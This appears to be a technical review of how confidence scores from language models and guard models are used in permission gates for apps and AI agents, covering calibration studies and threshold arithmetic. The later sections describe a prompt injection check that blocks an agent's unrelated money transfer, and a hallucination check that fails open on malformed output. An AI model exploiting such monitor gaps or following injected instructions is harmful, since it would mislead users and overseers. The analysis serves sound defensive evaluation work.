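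When a request also offers "allow once", a gate that treats both "allow" and "once" as a grant should add their probabilities. Suppose a model gives "allow" a probability of 0.5, "once" 0.4 and "deny" 0.1. The most probable token has a confidence of only 0.5, but the total probability of a grant is 0.9.

The team could get token probabilities from only two of OpenAI's three models. GPT-4o had a mean confidence of 86.5%, which rose with the strength of agreement among users (r = 0.51). GPT-4.1, the newer model, had a mean confidence of 97.0%, and its confidence had no relation to user agreement (r = −0.02).

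The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. That share is about 26% for GPT-4o and practically zero for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's confidence therefore carries some information about which requests are controversial, though most of its variation has other causes. If an operator replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and kept the same prompt, answer format and thresholds, the gate would still run, but its confidence value would no longer help identify controversial requests.

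### Agreement with the crowd and with one user

Even GPT-4o's correlation does not show that its confidence is calibrated. Correlation ignores the absolute level of a number. Suppose a share m of users chooses the majority's answer to a request, and a model always gives that answer with the confidence

c = 0.8 + 0.2 × m.

Confidence and consensus now correlate perfectly (r = 1). But on a request that splits users 60 to 40, the model's confidence is 0.92, while its answer matches a randomly chosen user's choice only 60% of the time. For a model with no information about the individual user, the calibrated value would be m, which is 0.60 here.

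The generic version of GPT-4o matched 66.5% of individual users' choices, roughly 20 points below its mean confidence. Expected calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so it would be at least about 0.2 when measured against users' own choices.

A second problem remains even if the confidence value is rescaled to equal m. The value would be right on average across users but could still be repeatedly wrong for the same users. If 90% of people deny a request, "deny, 0.90" is calibrated for the population, but for someone who grants every permission, the model is wrong on nearly every such request. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, found the same weakness in decisions about sharing data, where prompting a model to follow general privacy norms fails to capture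 individual users' preferences.

Personalization can widen this gap, although it is meant to close it. On the Airbnb calendar request, the personalized GPT-4o matched 55% of participants' choices, whereas denying the request for everyone would have matched 59%.

To learn whether confidence tracks what an individual user wants, an operator would have to test the calibration of personalized decisions against each user's own choices.

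### The setting with no wrongful grants

Groschupp and colleagues use different confidence thresholds for "allow" and "deny". Their main example requires 100% confidence for "allow" and 50% for "deny", and refers all other requests to the user. With these thresholds, the personalized GPT-4o decided 64.3% of requests itself. It made no wrongful grants, but about 30% of its decisions were wrongful denials. The paper's summary describes this as handling 64% of cases with no security-relevant errors.

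The paper does not say how many of those automatic decisions were grants, but its tables contain enough to work it out. Weighting the denial rates of the four kinds of task by their number of decisions shows that users denied about 55.5% of all requests. The model's own denial rate follows from its errors. It allowed 10.4% of requests that users had denied, and it denied 19.1% that they had allowed, so it denied

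55.5% − 10.4% + 19.1% = 64.2%

of all requests. The full breakdown is:

| | User allowed | User denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model allowed | 25.4% | 10.4% | 35.8% |
| Model denied | 19.1% | 45.1% | 64.2% |
| Total | 44.5% | 55.5% | 100% |

The model's denial rate of 64.2% is almost exactly the reported coverage of 64.3%. The share of its denials that were wrongful is 19.1/64.2, or 29.8%, which matches the reported 30%. A gate that enforced every denial and never granted anything would produce both numbers. Because the paper rounds the denial rates to whole percentages, the estimate of 64.2% could be off by up to half a percentage point. The figures might therefore also fit a few dozen automatic grants, but these would be a tiny part of the roughly 5,300 requests that the model would have allowed.

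The thresholds explain this. Softmax gives every token some probability, so no answer reaches exactly 100% unless the software rounds it up, and the first threshold blocks practically every grant. When a model chooses between two answers, the more probable one always has at least 50%, so the second threshold lets practically every denial through. The confidence value therefore has almost no effect on which answers pass at this setting.

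The claim of no security errors is therefore trivially true, because a gate that grants nothing cannot grant anything wrongly. It is no evidence that the model's confident grants are safe. By the 3/n rule, supporting even a 1% upper limit on the error rate would take about 300 grants without an error, and this setting produces few or none. The breakdown is somewhat worrying, because users had denied about 29% of the requests for which the model's answer was "allow". A useful threshold for "allow" would have to separate the safe requests from the others in this group.

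The model is of some use as a filter for denials. If 64% of requests were denied at random, 44.5% of those denials would go against the user's wishes; with the model, about 30% do. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad a wrongful denial is compared with interrupting the user. Suppose again that a wrongful grant carries a penalty of 100, a wrongful denial 5 and a referral 1. Per 100 requests, the total penalty would be about 1,140 for enforcing all of the model's decisions, about 131 for the policy in the main example, and 100 for asking the user every time. Automatic denial beats asking only if a wrongful denial is less than about 3.4 times as bad as an interruption. That may well be true when a notification arrives late, but probably not when a driver cannot reach a passenger because the app has no microphone access.

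In the example, the gate sends the user every request the model would have allowed, which is 36% of all requests. It silently refuses another 19% that the user would have granted. The user can correct a silent refusal only after noticing that a feature has stopped working.

### Users who changed their minds

After making their own choices, participants also rated decisions by the personalized GPT-4o. Each participant saw up to eight decisions with the model's reasons, and together they rated 1,298. In 611 cases, the model had allowed what the participant denied or denied what the participant allowed. Participants sided with the model in 48.61% of these cases and against it in 42.06%, and were unsure in the rest.

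| Participant's first choice | Cases | Sided with the model | Sided against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 326 | 59.82% | 30.67% |
| Allow once | 65 | 64.62% | 24.62% |
| Deny | 220 | 27.27% | 64.09% |

One reading is that the model corrected hasty choices. People overwhelmed by permission prompts may overlook that an app doesn't need their contacts, and a sentence of explanation can point this out. A comparison with answers the researchers had fixed in advance, which no explanation could have influenced, partly supports this reading. On 518 essential and sensitive requests where the model and the user disagreed, the model gave the expected answer 86% of the time.

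The explanations may instead have persuaded people regardless of whether the decision was right. Participants read an argument for the model's answer and none for their own, and agreeing in a study that an app should get less data had no consequences for them. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell correctness from persuasiveness here. A further experiment could separate the two by giving some participants equally fluent reasons for the opposite decision. If about half of them sided with those reasons too, the 48.61% would be weak evidence about the quality of the model's decisions.

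The accuracy figure depends on which of these readings is used. On requests without a scenario, the personalized GPT-4o matched 71% of the participants' first choices. The team also calculates an adjusted score of 87%, which counts a disagreement as a success if the participant changed their mind and agreed with the model, and assumes that the rated cases represent the rest. Under the persuasion reading, the extra 16 points measure how convincing the model's explanations are.

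The 27% who had denied a request and then accepted the model's "allow" matter most for a gate. If the gate had acted first, it would have wrongly granted each of these requests, and the user would have excused it afterwards. An app that could influence the explanation could exploit that effect, although the study assumed that no app would try.

### Token probabilities after training and reasoning

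Groschupp and colleagues considered having a model rate its own decisions but chose token probability instead, because earlier studies had found it more reliable in safety-critical fields. Later evidence supports this choice for GPT-4o. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested GPT-4o and three other models that answer without a reasoning phase on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. At 0.62, though, token probability is still a weak signal of correctness.

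The evidence on newer models is weaker. The permission study cites *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) on the output probabilities of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But that study measured the confidence that models state in words rather than their output probabilities.

A base model has only learned to predict text, and its token probabilities are often fairly well calibrated. Some miscalibration comes from post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points.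 Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. For the larger Gemma 3 model, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.25 in total.

The same study found that models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own. The researchers showed each model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of "true". That probability was about 16 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn of the conversation than when it was in the user's. A gate that uses a model to check its own access decision could therefore put the decision in the user's turn, which lowered this method's calibration error by about 10 points on average in the study.

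A confidence value that hardly varies is a more serious problem for a gate. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 open models and found that many post-trained ones put nearly all of their probability on a single answer, whatever the question. Mistral's models were the notable exception. Expected calibration error can miss this problem, as it did for the constant score of 0.80 in the invented log. GPT-4.1 seems to show the same pattern, since its confidence averaged 97.0% and was unrelated to user agreement, but Müller and colleagues did not test that model.

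Confidence values can fall within a very narrow range. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), one measure based on token probabilities gave all 300 test problems a confidence between 0.990 and 1.000, so a threshold of 0.95 would have passed every problem. The order of such values could still carry information, but an operator would have to set the threshold to three or four decimal places.

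Reasoning before the answer can cause the same collapse by a simple route. If the model has already written that the request should be denied, the token "deny" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this bias in an analysis that the researchers had planned in advance. In symbols, the probability that matters for the gate is

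P(deny) = Σ P(r) × P(deny | r),

where the sum runs over every line of reasoning r that the model might have produced. The decision token gives only P(deny | r) for the one line that it did produce. Suppose that seven of ten runs reason their way to "deny" and three to "allow", each with a final token probability of 0.99. Any single run reports 0.99, while the model as a whole favors "deny" with a probability of about 0.70.

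Experiments with and without reasoning support this. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni give ratings on a scale. The probability of the chosen rating was nearly always close to 1 with reasoning switched on, but lower and more varied with little or no reasoning.

Müller and colleagues found the collapse in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, which settled on one answer early in their reasoning, but not in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weighed several answers and kept their probabilities more evenly distributed. The researchers suspect that differences in training are responsible but could not check this. A Qwen3 model did collapse on the rating task, so the model family is not enough to predict the result. An operator has to test the exact model on the kind of request it will decide.

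The first of two possible remedies is to use the probabilities of the whole reasoning text. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found lower calibration error with this method than with the answer token alone for every combination of model and dataset, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. A geometric mean often worked better than an ordinary average, because one doubtful step lowers it more. For token probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.87 and the geometric mean is 0.83. These tests used mathematics problems, where one bad step often ruins the answer. It is unclear whether a doubtful word in an argument about privacy means as much.

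The second remedy is to sample the model repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree, which directly estimates the sum in the formula. This was the only well-calibrated method of the four that Müller and colleagues compared on long answers to science and mathematics questions. It multiplies the cost and delay of every request, and for permissions it would still measure the model's consistency. A consistent answer may not be the one the phone's owner wants.

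### Which models expose token probabilities

The availability of token probabilities varies by model, even within one company. OpenAI provided them for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5. Google's interface provided them for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the two Gemini models in the rating experiment. Kumaran notes that for many widely deployed models, with and without reasoning, stated confidence is the only measure available. The remedy that uses the whole reasoning text requires even more data from the provider, which would have to return a probability for every token of the reasoning.

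Open-weight models don't have this restriction, since whoever runs the model can read the score of every token. A gate that depends on token probability therefore needs either an open-weight model or a provider that keeps offering token probabilities in later versions.

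## Data sharing by AI agents: stated confidence and a score learned from other users

When a provider doesn't expose token probabilities, a system can still ask the model how sure it is. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. The model predicted whether a user would let an AI agent share a piece of personal data and stated a confidence with each prediction. The team predicted the same decisions with a score learned from other users' choices. That score needs no language model, so it gives a standard for how informative the stated confidence could have been.

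### What 205 people chose to share

The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions from a set of 65, which covered eight areas of life (such as finance, travel and entertainment), 21 tools and 142 types of data. In one question, the user asks for last year's tax filing details, and the participant decides whether the agent may give a tax tool the user's Social Security number.

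In five of each participant's 20 questions, the agent also asked for data that the task did not need. Participants saw a warning that this could happen. When they still mistook unneeded data for needed data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. The study scores predictions against the user's own choice, so a prediction that reproduces this oversharing counts as correct.

Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or give a yes or no with "ask me next time". Wu and colleagues tested their predictors only on the "always" and "never" answers. This excluded more than half of the answers about needed data, and probably the hardest requests. A good confidence value should be low on requests that users want to decide themselves, and the excluded answers could have been used to check whether it was.

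The team also dropped participants who gave "always" or "never" answers to fewer than five questions. That left 7,563 decisions from 181 people, of which 5,244 were permissions and 2,319 refusals. A program that allowed everything would be right 69% of the time.

### Three predictors

The first predictor is o3-mini, prompted with the user's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, followed by a list of the user's earlier decisions. It returns "allow" or "deny" and a confidence value.

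Collaborative filtering, the method behind many shopping and film recommendations, predicts a person's choice from the choices of similar people. If two users have given the same answers about banking and travel data, and one of them has also refused to share passport scans, the method predicts that the other will refuse too. Wu and colleagues used a version called LightGCN. It links each user to the requests that the user has answered and gives every user and every request a list of numbers. It then repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbors, so users with similar answers end up with similar lists. The score for user u and request r is the dot product of their lists:

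s(u, r) = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₙrₙ.

A request with the list (1.5, −0.5) would score 2.5 for a user with the list (2, 1). A higher score means the user is more likely to allow the request. Unlike o3-mini, the method cannot score a type of data that no user has yet decided on.

The hybrid predictor adds only the fairly certain filtering results to o3-mini's prompt, as lines of text. These results cover 35% of requests. When the researchers also added the less certain results, accuracy fell.

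The hybrid's accuracy depended heavily on the user's own earlier decisions. Without any, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than a program that allows everything, although such a program would also grant every request that users refused. Accuracy rose to 77.7% with decisions from one to four questions, and to 85.1% with the full history of 4 to 16 questions.

### Accuracy above and below the threshold

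Wu and colleagues report accuracy for all requests and for those above a strict threshold. They do not report it for the requests below the threshold, but it follows from the other figures. If a is the accuracy on all requests, c the coverage and h the accuracy above the threshold, then accuracy below the threshold is

(a − c × h) / (1 − c).

For o3-mini's stated confidence, this is (0.844 − 0.188 × 0.899) / 0.812, or about 83%. The last column of the table comes from this calculation and does not appear in the paper.

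| Predictor | Accuracy on all requests | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy above threshold | Accuracy below threshold (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, stated confidence | 84.4% | 0.90 | 18.8% | 89.9% | 83% |
| Hybrid | 85.1% | 0.91 | 25.9% | 94.4% | 82% |
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 3.17 | 27.3% | 95.8% | 79% |

Low accuracy below the threshold is good here because it means the errors are among the requests the gate would refer to the user. By this measure, stated confidence was the worst at separating correct decisions from wrong ones. Its accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher above the threshold than below, compared with 13 for the hybrid and 17 for collaborative filtering. About 20% of o3-mini's correct decisions and 12% of its wrong ones reached the threshold. For collaborative filtering, the shares were 31% and 7%. Stated confidence also had the lowest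 coverage, which should have made high accuracy easier to reach.

The filtering threshold of 3.17 is the distance between two cut-offs on the score, one that limits wrongful grants and one that limits wrongful denials. If the cut-offs were at −1 and 2.17, for example, the system would allow requests that score above 2.17, deny those below −1 and leave the rest undecided. A wider gap leaves more requests undecided. The threshold is not a probability and has no fixed maximum. It depends on the scale of the learned lists, so 3.17 could mean something else after retraining. Filtering gave the best ranking of the three, but an operator would have to convert its score to a probability before using it in the cost formulas for thresholds.

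The hybrid probably outperforms o3-mini alone more because it receives the filtering results than because it is better at detecting its own errors. o3-mini followed correct filtering results almost every time, but it also tended to follow wrong ones. Among the fifth of users whose decisions the hybrid predicted best, 99.5% of the filtering results in the prompt were correct, compared with 89.5% among the fifth it predicted worst. High confidence from the hybrid may therefore partly reflect agreement among similar users, which helps least when a user's preferences are unusual.

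The paper describes no separate data for choosing the three thresholds. If the team picked them after seeing the test results, accuracy on new requests would probably be somewhat lower than reported.

### Wrongful grants and differences between users

When the hybrid decided every request, it wrongly granted 15.2% of those that users had refused. Because users refused requests less often than they permitted them, these wrongful grants make up about 4.7% of all decisions and 7% of the hybrid's grants. Wrongful denials make up about 10.3% of all decisions and roughly 28% of the hybrid's denials. The personalized GPT-4o in the smartphone study made wrongful grants in 10.4% of all decisions, but that study kept its harder requests, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better.

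The paper does not separate the errors above the threshold into wrongful grants and wrongful denials, and the system's value depends on that split. Suppose again that a wrongful grant costs 100, a wrongful denial 5 and a referral to the user 1. For 100 requests, referring every one would cost 100. With its strict threshold, the hybrid would refer about 74 and make about 1.5 errors on the rest. If 31% of those errors were wrongful grants, as they are at full coverage, the total cost would be about 124. The hybrid would cost less than referring every request only if wrongful grants made up less than about 13% of its errors.

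Accuracy also varied widely between users. The hybrid was right more than 90% of the time for 35.4% of users, and for 12.7% it made no errors. For the fifth of users it predicted worst, average accuracy was 69.7%. For 37.2% of users, it granted none of the requests they had refused, but for just over half it granted more than 10% of them. It did worst for people whose willingness to share differed between areas of life. One user shared freely in travel and health but refused in finance and shopping, and the hybrid was right on only 49% of that user's decisions.

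Sensitive data caused particular trouble. For payment details, the hybrid wrongly refused 87.5% of the requests that users had allowed.

Wu and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for individual users or areas of life, but this would be hard with as few decisions per user as they collected. The average user contributed about 42 decisions, of which about 11 would pass the hybrid's threshold. Even if all 11 were correct, the 3/n rule would only support a claim that the user's error rate is below about 27%.

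### How reliable stated confidence is

Wu and colleagues write that earlier research has shown a model's confidence score to be reliable. They cite only *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), but in that paper Pawitan and Holmes found that models have a strong tendency to overstate their confidence.

Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini itself. On three difficult sets of questions, it was one of the two most overconfident of four reasoning models, and its stated confidence was mostly between 85% and 100%. Its calibration error rose almost in step with its error rate, as happens when a model gives similarly high numbers to easy and hard questions. On questions that the models kept getting wrong, more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers.

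In the permission data, by contrast, o3-mini's confidence was at least 0.90 on fewer than a fifth of requests, and 89.9% of those decisions were correct. That is close to calibrated, or slightly overconfident if many of the values were well above 0.90. One reason may be that the data lack the "ask me next time" answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. A gate in real use would also receive the hard requests, and nobody has shown that o3-mini's decisions with confidence of at least 0.90 would be as accurate on them.

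Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about mathematics, spatial reasoning, the wording of well-known texts and facts the models could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

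The best models were modestly underconfident about the unknowable facts. This is encouraging for permissions, since a model cannot look up a user's unstated preference either. But the result may not carry over, because the kiosk question is obviously unanswerable, while a model can easily produce a plausible argument about whether someone would share a travel itinerary.

A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another, even for closely related models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 when answering questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of the questions where it did. *ConfidenceBench* used different questions and told models that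 25 meant a random guess, while Dai and Wang labeled only the ends of the scale.

All six models mostly gave a few round numbers. For each one, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. The ranking of the values was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. But a small change in a gate's threshold can change its coverage a lot. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 on 42% of questions, so raising a threshold from 95 to 96 would send all of those cases to a person. If o3-mini also gives mostly round numbers, the hybrid's threshold of 0.91 may in practice work as a threshold of 0.95.

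Every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones a little better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang measure this separation with an efficiency ratio, where 1 means that confidence captures all the information available in the model's answers. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 60 to 100 did not spread out the models' confidence values, which stayed near the top.

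Stated confidence may also reflect whether a model will stick with its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, and later asked them either to commit to the answer or to tell a user "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence. In four models without a reasoning phase, stated confidence mostly predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. When Kumaran statistically removed what stated confidence shared with token probability, the remainder still predicted the choice but was barely related to correctness. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. In an access system, "allow, 0.95" might therefore mainly mean that the model would give the same answer again if challenged.

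### Overconfidence in agents

The evidence is less favorable for tasks with many steps, which are closer to an agent's work than quiz questions are. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the probability that it was correct.

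| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These rankings are close to chance. Estimates that agents made before starting work ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64, but 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. A finished repair may look convincing and distract the reviewer from the task's difficulty.

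Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad repairs, so it did not improve the ranking. Ordinary rescaling brought that model's ECE down to 0.01, but its AUROC was still 0.58, so the corrected estimates would be little use for deciding which repairs to accept. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, which suggests a real improvement, though the sample was again too small to be sure. Mei and colleagues found something similar with quiz questions, where asking for flaws in the earlier reasoning improved o3-mini's calibration but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

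*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model tested overestimated its chance of success, although most did better than chance at ranking single coding tasks by how likely they were to succeed. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In another experiment, models could accept or decline paid tasks and lost money when they failed. Their choices were roughly sensible given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many tasks.

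### Training models to state their confidence honestly

One cause of overconfidence is the training reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, this reward does not depend on confidence, so nothing in the training discourages confident errors.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

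R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. A correct answer with a confidence of 1 earns 1, a wrong answer with 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong answer with 0 earns 0. If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being correct. If p = 0.7, the model gets 0.49 on average by stating 0.7 and 0.40 by stating 1. The first term grows with p, so the model also gains by being right more often.

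*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty can reward deliberate errors, even though it favors honesty as the Brier penalty does. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest answer scores 0.25 on average.

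*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward formula by averaging over all possible thresholds for a gate. Suppose a gate acts on every answer whose confidence q exceeds a threshold t, gains 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong. Averaged over t from 0 to 1, the result is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

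Weighting all thresholds equally suits access decisions poorly, because the important threshold may be 0.99. A model that states 0.99 when its true chance is 0.90 loses only 0.09², or about 0.008, in expected reward. With the losses assumed earlier, the same error gives each grant ten times the expected loss of a referral. The method allows a developer to give high thresholds more weight.

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score directly to the tokens that express confidence, without reinforcement learning. It proves that the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available value closest to its true chance of being correct.

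The measured gains can be small. *SanSi* (2026) trained a model that chooses among fixed options with a reward that subtracts the model's stated probability, which on average has the same effect as a Brier penalty. Over three training runs, ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, while accuracy stayed about the same. On tasks related to the training tasks, ECE was 0.129 compared with 0.149, so both methods were less well calibrated even on slightly different material. Small models may be harder to train. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the planned method for teaching a 4-billion-parameter model to state its confidence failed, and that training worked only after a later change.

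A model's internal activations may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' activations that was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. They adjusted the activations so that the stated number matched the accuracy signal, which substantially reduced calibration error. Operators who can reach a model only through a provider's interface cannot use this method because it requires access to the model's internals.

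For permissions, any of these training methods would also need labels tied to individual users. A model trained on pooled decisions would learn only the share of users who agree with its answer, which can be far from the probability that a particular user agrees.

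## Guard models: a score for danger used to decide permission

Many AI products already score messages with a model and block those that score too high. The model is often a guard model, a language model trained to label a user's message or an assistant's reply as safe or unsafe. Its score estimates how likely the content is to be harmful, not whether a user would agree to a request. An operator who lets this score decide access assumes that the score is accurate about harm and that harm is a good guide to permission.

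### How guards and prompted judges produce a score

A guard such as Meta's Llama Guard reads a conversation together with a list of forbidden kinds of content and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Software then applies the softmax formula to the raw scores of these two tokens alone:

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s),

where u is the raw score of "unsafe" and s the raw score of "safe". Ignoring the other tokens can hide a failure. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.03 and "safe" 0.01, and spreads the other 0.96 over unrelated words. The formula reports 0.75, although the model was probably about to write something else entirely.

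A general-purpose model can do the same job if a prompt tells it what to look for. It typically returns a yes-or-no flag and a stated confidence, as in OpenAI's Guardrails library. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that compares an agent's tool calls with the user's goal. (Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model will read.) In one example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent tries to call a weather service and wire money to an unknown recipient. The check blocks the transfer because it is unrelated to the user's request.

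The check returns a flag, which is true if the action does not fit the user's goal, and a confidence from 0 to 1 that the action does not fit. The operator sets a threshold, which OpenAI defines as the minimum confidence that triggers a block. The example configuration uses 0.7. Taken together, these definitions give the rule

block if flagged = true and confidence ≥ 0.7.

Under this rule, a call that the model flags with a confidence of 0.6 goes ahead, and so does a call with flagged = false and a confidence of 0.9. The second output contradicts itself, but a model could easily produce it by reporting its confidence that the call is fine.

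### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of which contained an action that did not fit the user's goal. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an AUROC of 0.993. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it caught 98.6% of those with a mismatched action. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught none at that false-alarm rate, probably because it gave more than 1% of the harmless conversations its highest confidence value.

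Half of the test conversations were bad, a far higher share than most operators would see. If one tool call in 1,000 is misaligned, 100,000 calls contain 100 bad ones. At the rates above, the default model would catch about 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. The synthetic cases also look easy, such as one in which an agent that should schedule a meeting also requests the user's bank accounts.

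OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* lets operators test the checks on their own labeled data. It reports precision (the share of flagged items that were bad), recall (the share of bad items that the check flagged), F1 (which combines the two), and AUROC. These metrics measure how accurate the flags are and how well the confidence values rank bad items above good ones. The tool lists no measure of calibration, so an operator cannot learn from the published results whether a confidence of 0.7 means a 70% chance that an action is misaligned.

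### A zero that means "no answer"

Another check in the library compares a model's factual claims with reference documents. According to OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, if the judging model returns malformed output, the check reports flagged = false and confidence = 0.0, and puts an error message in a separate field.

Here a zero means that the software has no answer, but the check would also return zero if the judge had found nothing wrong with the content. A gate that reads only the flag and the confidence cannot tell the two cases apart and lets both through, which engineers call failing open. The zeros also corrupt later tests. If 20 of 1,000 checks fail, the log contains 20 entries that look like complete certainty, though the model never expressed any.

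OpenAI documents this behavior only for the hallucination check. The documentation for the prompt injection check does not cover malformed output, so anyone who relies on that check should test how it handles such output. An access gate should treat a missing answer as a separate outcome and refer the request to a person.

### Calibration of the first guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. For users' messages, average ECE ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama Guard. For assistants' replies, it ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for one of the HarmBench classifiers. The guards were mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their predictions a confidence above 0.9.

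An average ECE hides large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on one set of dangerous requests and 0.338 on OpenAI's moderation data. On jailbreaks, messages written to get around a model's safety training, it classified well (F1 of 0.93) but had an ECE of 0.349.

The team then tried three corrections that need no retraining. One was temperature scaling, which they fitted on one small dataset and applied to the others. It lowered the average error on replies for eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.005 to 0.033. The error rose for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine.

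Contextual calibration needs no labeled data, because it measures the guard's bias from its scores for an empty message and divides that bias out. Llama Guard 3, for example, gave a single space a 90.5% probability of being safe. Suppose it scores a real message as 90% safe and 10% unsafe. Dividing gives 0.90/0.905 = 0.99 and 0.10/0.095 = 1.05, and after rescaling, the message is 51% unsafe. Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can therefore reverse a decision. It helped five of the six guards that score users' messages, but on replies it nearly tripled MD-Judge's error to 0.333. The third method, which estimates the bias from a batch of unlabeled messages, was usually less effective than contextual calibration on users' messages. No guard's average error was below 0.11, with or without a correction.

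Liu and colleagues also found that when guards judge an assistant's reply, their scores partly reflect the user's question instead. When they replaced the reply with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 63% probability of being safe after a harmless question and 16% after a harmful one.

### Newer guards

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows seven. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the guard gave the true label, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 1.

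| Guard | ECE | Log loss | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 | 0.927 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 | 0.873 |
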